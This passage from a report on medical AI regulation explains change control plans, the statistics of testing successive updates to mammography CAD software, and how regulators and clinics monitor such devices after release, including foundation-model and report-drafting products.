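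Makers may also find it hard to predict what they will want to change, as R2 would have with digital machines. This may partly explain why so few have plans. Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and concluded that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. A maker that guesses wrong loses only the effort of writing the plan, because it can still apply in the usual way. It can sometimes revise its plan through a special 510(k), a type of application for changes to a company's own device.

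Speed is the strongest argument for these plans. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* describes the older rules as a minor problem for models that are retrained occasionally but a major one for models that learn in near real time. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns of regulatory bottlenecks without well-designed plans. With a plan, a maker that retrained its model monthly would no longer have three or four versions waiting for FDA review.

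Updates made under a plan would still have to be tested on cases. If each test uses 400 cancers and a quarter of them must be new, monthly updates would require 1,200 new cancers a year. At five cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening 240,000 women. A large company could collect the images from many clinics, but a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would find about 50 cancers in that time, half of what it needs for one update. Plans therefore make frequent updates practical for a model that every clinic shares, but much less so for a model that each hospital retrains on its own patients.

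### The European Union's rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. High-risk AI systems, which include much medical AI, must pass a conformity assessment before they can be sold. For most such medical devices, the assessment involves an independent organisation called a notified body. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the maker defined at the first assessment and recorded in its technical documentation. The exemption applies to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. The FDA is willing to consider such devices but has not publicly authorised one.

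The Act does not specify how much detail the maker must provide about future changes, whereas the FDA's guidance runs to 45 pages. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator also published joint principles in 2023, under which planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. In Europe, two laws overlap. The AI Act's idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which relies mainly on notified bodies and makers' quality systems to control changes. A retrained mammography program might therefore be exempt under the AI Act and still need a notified body's agreement under the device rules.

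The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for AI in medical devices, as adopted, do not apply until August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. Makers of mammography software have therefore not yet had to rely on the exemption.

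## Testing a series of updates statistically

A predetermined change control plan sets the tests for versions that nobody has built yet, so its value depends on whether those tests still work for the tenth or twentieth update. A test that is sound for one approval can fail over a long series because small losses in performance add up, a maker gets many chances to pass by luck, and developers gradually fit their software to a reused test set even if they never see its cases.

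### Small losses that add up

No finite test can prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one. Makers therefore use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. If the margin is 2 percentage points of sensitivity, the new version passes when the entire confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) is above −2 points.

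Drug researchers use the term "biocreep" for the danger of repeating non-inferiority tests. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next round of trials, so treatments become less effective over time.

With a 2-point margin, a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% over five updates is an unlikely worst case, because a version that is truly 2 points worse passes a test at the 5% level only one time in 20. Versions with smaller losses are more likely to pass. If the test set is large enough for an equally good version to pass 80% of the time, a version that is 1 point worse passes about a third of the time. If a maker proposed 20 versions, each 1 point worse than the one on sale, about seven would pass, and sensitivity would fall from 85% to about 78%.

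A company could do this without meaning to. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that a company may simplify a model to make it cheaper, or train it on data that do not represent later patients.

Breast screening studies have used margins wider than 2 points. Kelly and colleagues allowed Google's system to be up to 5 points less sensitive than the first human reader, and called this stringent by the standards of earlier screening research. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* used a relative margin of 5%, which is about 4 points at a sensitivity of 85%. Both studies made a single comparison with human readers. If a maker applied a 5-point margin to every update, five updates could lower sensitivity from 85% to 60%.

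Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from adding up over a series of updates. If the original finds 85% of cancers and the margin is 2 points, a version that finds less than 83% should fail, however many updates came before it. But the original becomes a weak standard once the software has improved. A maker whose latest version finds 90% of cancers could replace it with one that finds 84%. The FDA therefore advises comparing each new version with the latest one as well.

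Comparing an update with the original also takes more cases than comparing it with the previous version. When a maker runs two versions on the same cancers, the uncertainty comes from the cancers on which their results differ. For an equally good version to have an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level, the test needs about 6.2 × *d* / *m*² cancers, where *d* is the share of cancers on which the results differ and *m* is the margin. In the Norwegian study, two versions of Transpara differed on about 9% of the cancers found at screening. With *d* at 10% and a 2-point margin, the test needs about 1,550 cancers. If several updates raise the difference from the original to 20% of cancers, it needs about 3,100.

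According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, drug regulators typically want a margin that ensures a new drug keeps at least half of the older drug's effect, or a narrower one if a smaller loss would already matter to patients. The paper adds that companies may set wide margins to avoid the cost of huge trials. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, argues that the margin should be based on the older drug's original trials against placebo.

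For CAD, the equivalent of a placebo is a radiologist reading without the software. Transpara raised radiologists' average AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. To keep at least half of that gain, a later version would have to bring them to at least 0.88. A maker cannot check this demanding standard by running two programs on stored images.

A maker can also limit how much of the model changes. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes two procedures that FDA scientists developed with the University of California, San Francisco. Both procedures adjust the output of a fixed original model and guarantee that the result is non-inferior to it. In simulations and a study of chronic lung disease risk, both did better than the unchanged model.

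### Twenty chances to pass

Even when updates are tested against the original, one can pass by luck. An update that is no better than the version on sale still has a 5% chance of passing a test for improvement at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *G* such updates passes is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*G*, which is 23% for five updates, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50.

The chance of a harmful model passing also grows within a single update if the maker tests many candidates and picks one that passes. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. The search led to the release of a harmful model in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of candidates, and in 3.0% with one.

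The Bonferroni correction, the simplest method, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. For 20 updates, each test would use a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the chance of one or more false passes would be at most 5%. Each test would then need about 2.2 times as many cases to have the same chance of approving a good update.

A maker that does not know how many updates it will release can give each one a smaller share of the allowance than the last. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the *r*-th update a share of 6/(π²*r*²). These shares add up to 1 over an endless series, so the total risk stays within the allowance. With a total of 5%, the first update would get 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the 20th 0.008%. The 20th would need about 3.5 times as many cases as a single test at 5%.

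### Approval policies in simulation

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated companies that keep proposing new versions of a diagnostic program and compared six policies for approving them. Four of the policies tested whether a new version was less than 5 points worse on both sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one.

The two strictest policies tested each version against every version approved before it, starting with the oldest. A bad approval meant releasing a version that was unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. Both policies capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any 15 consecutive steps, so old tests eventually stopped counting toward the cap. The second policy allowed more errors after the software had clearly improved.

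The table gives average sensitivity over 50 runs. In the first scenario, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, proposals improved at first, then repeatedly declined and recovered. In the third, the company retrained its model on a growing dataset.

| Policy | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Cycles: final sensitivity | Growing data: average over the period |
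|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Uninformative model | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Test against all approved versions, with a cap on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, with a larger allowance after improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

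Bio-creep appears in the first column, where testing against only the latest version led to a loss of more than 7 points. Testing against only the original failed in the second scenario because it accepted about 42 updates, many of them worse than the version they replaced. The strict policies did well in both scenarios.

Strict policies delay improvement. In the third scenario, every policy that allowed updates ended at a sensitivity of about 95%, but the strict ones took longer to reach it. Requiring any test at all lowered average sensitivity from 92.2% to about 84%, and capping errors lowered it by only another 1.5 to 2 points.

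These results assume that the patients stay the same. In a further test, how well each version performed changed over time, as it might when hospitals replace their scanners. In that test, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a program that was never updated. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that control errors under such shifts.

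### Learning a test set without seeing it

The simulated companies had new cases at every step. Real makers may not, and will want to reuse their test images. Suppose a maker submits a version, learns that it found 84.2% of the test cancers, adjusts it, learns that it now finds 84.6%, and keeps the adjustment. Although no developer has looked at the test images, the maker is keeping changes that happen to suit those particular cancers. After many rounds, the test score rises faster than performance on new patients.

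In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer repeatedly testing updates on the same data, with 50 attempts on a test set of 100 cases. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. They started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer slightly changed the weight of one irrelevant variable at a time, up or down, and kept going in that direction if the change passed. With an uncorrected test at the 10% level, at least one inferior update passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the test results indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025.

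A maker can limit this by releasing less information from each test. One method adds random noise to the results, but it needs very large test sets or so much noise that the results are of little use. Another method rounds the results. The researchers rounded as far as possible, so the developer learned only whether an update had passed.

Even a yes-or-no result can influence what the developer tries next. The number of possible histories therefore doubles with each test, and a series of 15 tests has 32,767 possible comparisons, all of which a Bonferroni correction has to cover. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and a developer whose updates were mostly good, an average of two out of 15 attempted updates were approved with that correction.

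Better procedures reuse the error allowance by moving an update's share to later tests when the update passes. The best procedure also required the developer to write an exact recipe for hypothetical updates in advance, and it accounted for how closely the real updates resembled them. It approved 5.5 updates on average, and the final AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75. The procedures ranked in the same order for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, though the differences were smaller. A change control plan already contains much of the recipe that the best procedure requires.

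Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested the reuse of test cases over much longer series of updates. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and scores on the same 2,000 test cases determined which were kept. When the best scorer in each round was kept, about 19% of the accepted changes did not improve performance on new data. A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests prevented false improvements, but only 1.3 changes were accepted per run, and accuracy rose by 2.35 points.

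Their own method returns only the decision and divides the error allowance according to how many updates have already passed. If one update has passed in the first nine rounds, and each round had one candidate, there are nine possible histories to correct for instead of 512. The method accepted 3.2 changes per run, none of them false, and accuracy rose by 7.02 points. Keeping the best scorer in each round raised accuracy by 7.04 points, even though some of the improvements were false. In this experiment, controlling errors reduced the number of changes but did not produce a better final model. Fewer changes still help in a hospital, where radiologists have to adjust to each new version.

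With 10,000 test cases, the Bonferroni correction did almost as well, at 6.90 points against 7.19, so the larger test set removed most of the disadvantage of a crude correction.

Testing each update on new cases avoids the problem of reuse, but if the model and the test set change together, a higher score may only mean that the new cases are easier. FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) note this problem in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* and propose running the old version on the new cases as well. They define learning, which measures what the update achieved, as the new version's score on the new cases minus the old version's score on them. Potential is how far the old version's score drops from the old cases to the new ones, and it measures how much harder the new cases are. Retention is the new version's average score on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent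 ones.

They tried these measures on models that classified chest X-rays through four updates, as the mix of patients and X-ray equipment changed. When they let only the last layer of the network change, performance declined, and the measures showed that this was because learning never reached potential. In another run, the highest score came at the step with the lowest potential, so easier cases explained much of that score.

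Fresh cases are most expensive in a randomised trial, where each new version would need new patients. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing data from trials of earlier versions. In its three case studies, successive versions agreed on 46 to 65% of cases. If patients on whom both versions agree need not be recruited again, a trial could shrink by up to about half. The saving disappears if the patient population has changed between trials.

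### Good updates that fail

Caution also blocks improvements, and two papers from October 2026 measured how many. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined the common rule of accepting any update that scores better on validation data. Of the updates this rule accepted, 12.5% to 25.6% were no better on data not used to choose them. Most of these had gained very little, and 38% to 64% of the accepted updates with a gain of half a point or less were false improvements.

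Sunaryono's alternative chooses an update on two thirds of the cases and tests it on the remaining third, rotating until every third has been used for testing. It accepts the update only if the lower bound on the gain exceeds half a point. False improvements fell to at most 1.7%, but the method kept only 34 to 80% of the worthwhile updates that the simple rule had accepted. It kept 80% on 12 clinical tasks, whose data included screening mammography.

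The choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of rule. On those clinical tasks, the simple rule was wrong 20% of the time when the measure weighed cases found against false alarms at a fixed threshold. The simple rule was wrong 0.3% of the time when the measure was the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the stricter rule was no better on that measure.

Sun, Zeng and Wang avoided reusing test data by simulating new data for every update. Their main example was software that decides whether two drug products are equivalent. No version should wrongly declare equivalence more than 5% of the time. A language model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without checks, every run released a version that exceeded the limit. With a fixed set of stored tests, 20% of the runs did. With new data for each update, a fixed reference and a shrinking error allowance, none did, and the final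 software was 82% as powerful as the version chosen by a procedure that knew the true error rates.

The method has been suggested for use under change control plans. It requires simulated data that match real data, which is feasible for blood measurements in a drug trial. Simulating mammograms well enough to detect a 2-point loss of sensitivity is much harder, so CAD makers will probably still need images from real patients.

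### What a regulator would have to specify

The evidence supports comparing each update with both the original version and the version just before it. The maker would have to keep both in working order and run them on every test set. If new X-ray machines make the original unusable, a new study of radiologists reading without the software could serve as the reference instead.

The number of cancers a test needs depends mostly on the margin. At 10% disagreement between versions, a 5-point margin needs about 250 cancers, or 50,000 screened women at five cancers per 1,000. A 2-point margin needs 1,550 cancers, or 310,000 women. A test set of 400 cancers supports a margin of about 4 points. If the new version actually finds 1 percentage point more of the cancers than the old one, it needs only about 700 to pass with a 2-point margin.

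Regulators also have to set limits for subgroups, such as women with dense breasts or those imaged on a particular machine. If a rule releases an update unless it is significantly worse in some subgroup, a small test set makes release more likely. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that exceeded the permitted loss in one of 32 subgroups, with 512 cases in each. That rule released it in 99.7% of trials, whereas a rule requiring proof of non-inferiority in every subgroup released it in 2.6%. The FDA relied on the weaker kind of reasoning in 2002, when it accepted the rise in Second Look's work-up rate as statistically insignificant.

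Because an update must pass in every subgroup, the error allowance does not have to be divided among them, but good updates fail more often. An update with an 80% chance of passing in each of four subgroups has only a 41% chance of passing in all four if the results are independent. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, this strict rule kept the old model every time because there were too few cases. A regulator would therefore have to choose a few subgroups that matter most, or accept wider margins for them.

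Finally, each test needs some new cases. The plan should state how many of the cancers in each test must be new, how often the maker may reuse the others, and what its developers are told when an update fails. The error allowance should cover the whole plan, including candidate updates that the maker abandons.

Feng, Emerson and Simon doubted that an automatic policy could control errors indefinitely without rejecting too many good updates. They suggested that experts do a full analysis every couple of years and let the policy handle the updates in between. Frequent reviews would also limit the number of cases each test needs. A plan that allows three updates between reviews needs about 40% more cases per test than a single approval, and one that allows 20 needs more than twice as many.

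## Monitoring performance after a device is in use

Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest a full expert review every couple of years, but this works only if somebody knows how the software has performed in clinics since the last one. The FDA learns this mainly from reports of harm, recalls, and studies it sometimes requires when it approves a device. These sources are more likely to reveal that a pump has stopped working than that a program is missing cancers.

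### Reports and recalls

Federal rules require makers to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Doctors can also report problems but do not have to. In a recall, the maker corrects or withdraws the product, usually because a report or the maker's own tests have revealed a fault.

In 2018, the FDA argued for moving mammography CADe to class II partly on the basis of ten years without an adverse event report. Screening still missed many cancers. Lehman and colleagues measured 0.76 cancers diagnosed between screenings per 1,000 women screened with CAD. At that rate, the 4.3 million Medicare screenings read with CAD in 2008 would have been followed by about 3,300 such cancers. Some were not visible on the mammogram, and the software had marked others that the radiologist dismissed, so nobody knows how many the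 software missed.

A missed cancer rarely leads to a report. The doctor who diagnoses the cancer a year later may work at another clinic and has little reason to ask what a computer marked on an old mammogram. If the first clinic did not store the marks, nobody can check them.

ECRI, a non-profit organisation that works on patient safety, opened its voluntary reporting network to errors involving AI on 25 August 2026 (ECRI, 2026). Its staff investigate the reports and share the findings with whoever sent them. The network can collect reports of failures that users notice, such as a program crashing or labelling the wrong side of the body, but it will probably receive few reports of missed cancers.

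### The study R2 had to do

As a condition of approval, R2 had to run a study after approval, which can detect failures that nobody would report. R2 submitted a protocol on 16 December 1998, nearly six months after the approval, and the FDA accepted it on 10 February 1999, according to beudamed's copy of the record for supplement S003. The record describes the protocol in one sentence and doesn't include the number of clinics, the measurements or any results. It is unclear whether R2 published the findings. Researchers carried out the large studies of CAD in routine screening using clinics' own records and cancer registries.

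R2 could have found enough mammograms to test its 1998 claim. Fenton's team considered 750,000 necessary. Thirty-eight clinics that each screened 10,000 women a year could have supplied that many from the year before they installed the system and the year after. Those clinics would have been a small fraction of the ones that eventually bought it. Linking each mammogram to any later diagnosis would have been harder.

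The question came up again with R2's ImageChecker CT, which marks possible lung nodules on chest scans after a radiologist has read them. In February 2004 the FDA's Radiological Devices Panel recommended that the agency require a clinical efficacy study after approval, as well as a new analysis of the existing data, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2 CAD Panel Conditions*. The FDA approved the product on 8 July. The agency's public overview, *ImageChecker CT CAD Software System* (2004), describes how the system can improve detection but does not mention a post-approval study.

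The panel's request suggests that its members thought the benefit in clinics was still uncertain. A study after approval can resolve this uncertainty, but the maker has less reason to hurry once the product is on sale.

Few makers of newer devices seem to have done such studies voluntarily. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

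### What a radiologist can notice

In its petition, Harrison.ai relied on radiologists to notice when a device became less safe. The FDA replied in its April 2026 letter that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the radiologist and the software are right until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis, as Carey reports. As part of this point, the FDA said it often takes a biopsy to tell a true mark on a screening mammogram from a false one.

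This argument is convincing for single marks, because radiologists dismiss most marks without a biopsy, and each dismissal is a judgement that may be wrong. It is even stronger for cancers that the software leaves unmarked, since nobody biopsies a spot that neither the radiologist nor the program has picked out.

The petition's argument was stronger for changes in the number of marks. A radiologist who cannot tell whether one mark is right may still notice that the program has started to mark twice as many spots, but would have no similar sign that it was missing more cancers.

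The diagnoses that would reveal a decline in performance also arrive late. Lehman and colleagues waited up to 12 months to decide whether a woman had had cancer when she was screened, and Kelly and colleagues waited 39. If a program got worse in January 2027, a clinic using the 12-month rule would have complete results for the women screened that year at the end of 2028, and one using the 39-month rule would have them in March 2031. If the maker updated the program monthly, the clinic would be using a version about two dozen updates later by the end of 2028.

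### How many clinics it takes

Most clinics are also too small to measure sensitivity well. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year, with 5 cancers per 1,000, sees 50 cancers. If the software finds 85% of them, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. The clinic could measure a sensitivity anywhere from about 75% to 95% even if the software's performance had not changed.

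Suppose the clinic investigates whenever the software misses 13 or more of the 50 cancers. That would happen in 3% of years with an unchanged program and in 19% of years if sensitivity had fallen to 80%, so the clinic would usually not notice the drop.

Clinics can pool their data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from *p* to *q*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about (1.645√(*p*(1−*p*)) + 0.84√(*q*(1−*q*)))² / (*p*−*q*)² cancers. This formula treats the old sensitivity as known exactly, but it comes from a test with its own margin of error, often on different kinds of cases. Comparing one year with the year before is therefore more realistic, but takes about twice as many cancers in each year.

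| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed if the old figure is exact | Clinics pooling one year | Cancers needed per year when comparing two years | Clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 2 | 197 | 4 |
| 85% to 80% | 342 | 7 | 713 | 15 |
| 85% to 83% | 2,041 | 41 | 4,154 | 84 |

Fifteen clinics are therefore enough to detect a 5-point fall from one year to the next, if they all use the same version at the same threshold. If each monthly update had to pass the same check against a fixed figure, it would take more than 80 clinics to find the 342 cancers needed before the next version arrived. A hospital that adapted the model to its own patients could count only its own cases and would need about seven years to find that many.

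Pooling can also hide a failure. If sensitivity falls by 20 points at one of the 15 clinics, perhaps because of a new scanner, the average falls by only 1.3 points.

Clinics that monitor performance are likely to detect extra recalls long before missed cancers, because nearly every woman screened contributes to the recall count and the clinic knows its decision straight away. Detecting a rise in the recall rate from 10% to 13%, about what Fenton's team found, would take around 670 women, or less than four weeks at one clinic.

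### Watching images and scores

A clinic can also monitor the images that go into the software and the scores that come out. In the earlier example of a scanner that lowered every score by 0.3, the share of women flagged fell from 10.5% to 6.1%. A clinic could detect that drop with about 260 women, or less than two weeks of screening. The blurred images in the same example reduced sensitivity more than the scanner did, but changed the share flagged by about 0.1 percentage points. Detecting that change from the scores alone would take roughly 400,000 women, or 40 years at one clinic.

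Measuring image sharpness might expose the blurring sooner, but it would not show whether the software was performing better or worse. The ultrasound upgrade that Cai and colleagues studied, for example, helped two models and harmed a third. Staff alerted to a change in the images would still have to test the software on cases with known diagnoses.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a clinic tests every week, at the 5% level, whether the share of mammograms flagged has changed, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Setting the limit so that an unchanged program crosses it one week in 1,000 reduces this chance to 5%, but small changes then take longer to detect.

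Rereading unflagged mammograms is slow for a different reason, which is that missed cancers are rare. In the example of 10,000 women above, the software misses seven or eight cancers among about 9,000 unflagged mammograms. A radiologist who reread 1,000 of these at random would expect to come across fewer than one missed cancer.

### Going back to an earlier version

If an alarm follows an update, the clinic or the manufacturer could restore the previous version, or software could do so automatically. This makes sense when the update caused the problem and the old version still works. If a new scanner caused the problem, the old version would receive the same images and might do no better.

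An automatic switch back to an earlier version needs a trigger that responds within weeks, which rules out sensitivity and leaves measures such as the recall rate or the share flagged. These measures can also rise because the software has improved. In the Norwegian comparison, the newer version of Transpara gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening, but also to more of the women recalled unnecessarily. A rule based only on the unnecessary recalls would have withdrawn the better version. Radiologists would also have to readjust to the old marks after a switch back. Trials are needed to show whether automatic return prevents more errors than it causes, and for now a warning to a named person seems safer.

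Hospitals often have not decided who has the authority to take a tool offline. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle this before they introduce the tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The article distinguishes between overriding a tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again. Schabacker also doubted that requiring a clinician to look at each image offers much protection, since a brief glance does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors.

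### Registries and accreditation

A registry is the obvious way to pool data from 15 or more clinics. The American College of Radiology runs one for AI, called Assess-AI. In its comments on Harrison.ai's petition, the College proposed that exempt devices be required to support a registry's data format, and that makers sell them only to sites that had agreed by contract to take part for as long as they used the device. It also wanted public summaries of the results, with separate figures for subgroups of patients and types of equipment, which would make it easier to spot one failing clinic among many.

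The College would benefit if the FDA adopted its proposal, since it named its own registry as an example. But the evidence from mammography supports monitoring through registries, because the clearest findings about CAD came from registries that link mammograms to later diagnoses. A registry that only compares the software with the radiologist's report would measure how often they agree, not which was right. A registry for changing software would also need to record the software version, which Fenton's team lacked, and the threshold and scanner for every examination.

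In 2016 the FDA funded the creation of NESTcc, the coordinating centre of a national system for evaluating health technology. NESTcc later began a programme to look for safety signals across medical devices.

The College launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI on 1 December 2026, and ten pilot sites will start in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Assessors will examine the site instead of the product, including its governance, staff training, monitoring, and local acceptance testing, in which a site tries the software on its own cases before relying on it. Each facility will also keep an inventory of its AI tools.

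There are no results yet. Local testing should catch a large mismatch between software and scanner, like the one in the Swiss study. It would not detect a 5-point fall in sensitivity, because a single clinic sees too few cancers.

### The FDA's request for comment

On 30 September 2025, the FDA began asking the public how to monitor AI-enabled devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the agency acknowledged that makers and others evaluate many AI devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures organisations use, where their data come from, what prompts a closer investigation,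 and how they respond when performance declines. It also asked how users' behaviour affects performance over time, which had been the hardest question to answer about CAD before its approval.

The agency was mainly interested in methods already used at scale and supported by evidence from practice. It stated that the document did not propose any policy change. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. Respondents included the American Hospital Association, which wrote on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and ECRI, which lists its response in *AI Resources*.

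Four months later the FDA cited the limitations of postmarket monitoring as one reason to refuse Harrison.ai's petition, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. In 2020 it had declined to require postmarket data for mammography CADe. The two positions are compatible, but together they leave the FDA relying mostly on premarket review, which cannot measure how a device performs after a year of use.

The FDA (2026) raised monitoring again on 18 August in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In October it listed AI guidance among its priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

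The FDA also paid for some of the missing infrastructure. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will set up an advisory group of American hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish the results on public dashboards.

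Twelve months is too short for screening mammography, because doctors will not yet have diagnosed many of the cancers the software missed. It may be enough for software that looks for blood clots or fractures, where a specialist can often confirm the answer within days. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so a full year of data from all of them is unlikely before spring 2028.

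## Generative and general-purpose AI under an approval model

Clinics that monitor mammography CAD can count cancers found, cancers missed and women recalled. The results of generative AI, which produces new text or images, are seldom as simple to count, and general-purpose systems such as chatbots have no fixed task.

The 1998 approval of ImageChecker relied on four conditions. R2 sold the program for one intended use, marking regions on screening mammograms. Each copy ran an identifiable version, so R2 could compare version 2.2 with its predecessor on the same films. The outcome was countable, because a mark either fell on a cancer or did not. And a trained radiologist, who had already read the films, made the decision. Newer systems lack some or all of these conditions:

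| | ImageChecker | Chest X-ray detector built on a broad model | Software that drafts radiology reports | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Marks on screening mammograms | Marks for four kinds of finding | A whole report, with any finding in it | Whatever the user asks |
| Version | One program until R2 released another | One release, on a model that other products share | One release, but its wording may vary between runs | The provider can change the model, its instructions or its tools at any time |
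| Outcome | Cancers marked and false marks | The same, for each kind of finding | Omissions, invented findings, wrong side, wrong severity | No common measure |
| User who decides | Radiologist, after a full reading | Radiologist, with the software as an aid | Radiologist, who edits the draft | Anyone |

### A broad model cleared for a narrow task

A foundation model is a large model trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many tasks. The radiology software company DeepHealth trained one on a large number of chest X-rays. On 16 September 2026 it announced 510(k) clearance for Chest XRay, a product built on that model (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The product marks nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the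 lungs, such as trapped air that can make a lung collapse.

Chest XRay is CADe, like ImageChecker, and radiologists use it alongside their own reading. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) repeats the company's description of Chest XRay as one of the first cleared products of its kind. All four conditions of the 1998 approval still hold. The FDA reviews the product that contains the model, whatever else the model has learned, and a tester can count that product's correct and false marks on stored X-rays.

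The breadth of the model mainly helps the developer. DeepHealth expects it to speed up work on further findings, and European customers use a product with the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year. In the United States, however, each further finding will probably need its own application. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would not usually remove that need, because the changes it covers must stay within the device's intended use.

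Sharing one model also means that a fault in it can affect every task and product that uses it. If DeepHealth retrained the model to find more nodules, the scores for the other three kinds of finding could change too, so the company would have to retest all four. It would also have to retest any other product that used the new version.

The FDA has cleared at least one device that contains a language model, a program trained to produce text. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes that device, UpDoc, which received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. But MedTech Dive wrote after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may differ on whether a device counts as using generative AI in this way if its language model only conducts the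 conversation.

### Software that writes the report

Several companies have developed software that drafts radiology reports for a radiologist to correct. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device designation to First Read, which drafts text from chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai, whose petition the FDA had refused in April, announced the same designation for its own drafting software in late November. That software uses the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports.

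Breakthrough Device Designation gives a maker closer contact with FDA reviewers and priority in review, but it does not permit sale. Harrison.ai's software is for investigational use only. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation, although Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four Breakthrough devices.

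In a pilot study, radiologists spent 49% less time on their reports when they saw a Harrison.ai draft than when they read unaided. In an internal test on 14 important kinds of finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This is the same type of figure as ImageChecker's 77% and Second Look's 62.7%. It would measure a benefit only if radiologists accepted every correct suggestion, and it leaves out the draft's own errors.

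Suppose an unaided radiologist finds 90 of 100 abnormalities, and the draft contains 6 of the other 10 but omits 15 of the 90 the radiologist would have found. If the radiologist trusts the draft enough to overlook a third of those 15, they gain 6 findings and lose 5. The 63% figure would be correct, but patients would hardly benefit.

Taplin's experiment with mammography CAD is a reason to worry about such losses. A maker of drafting software could require a full reading first, as ImageChecker's instructions did, but this would probably use up some of the time the drafts save.

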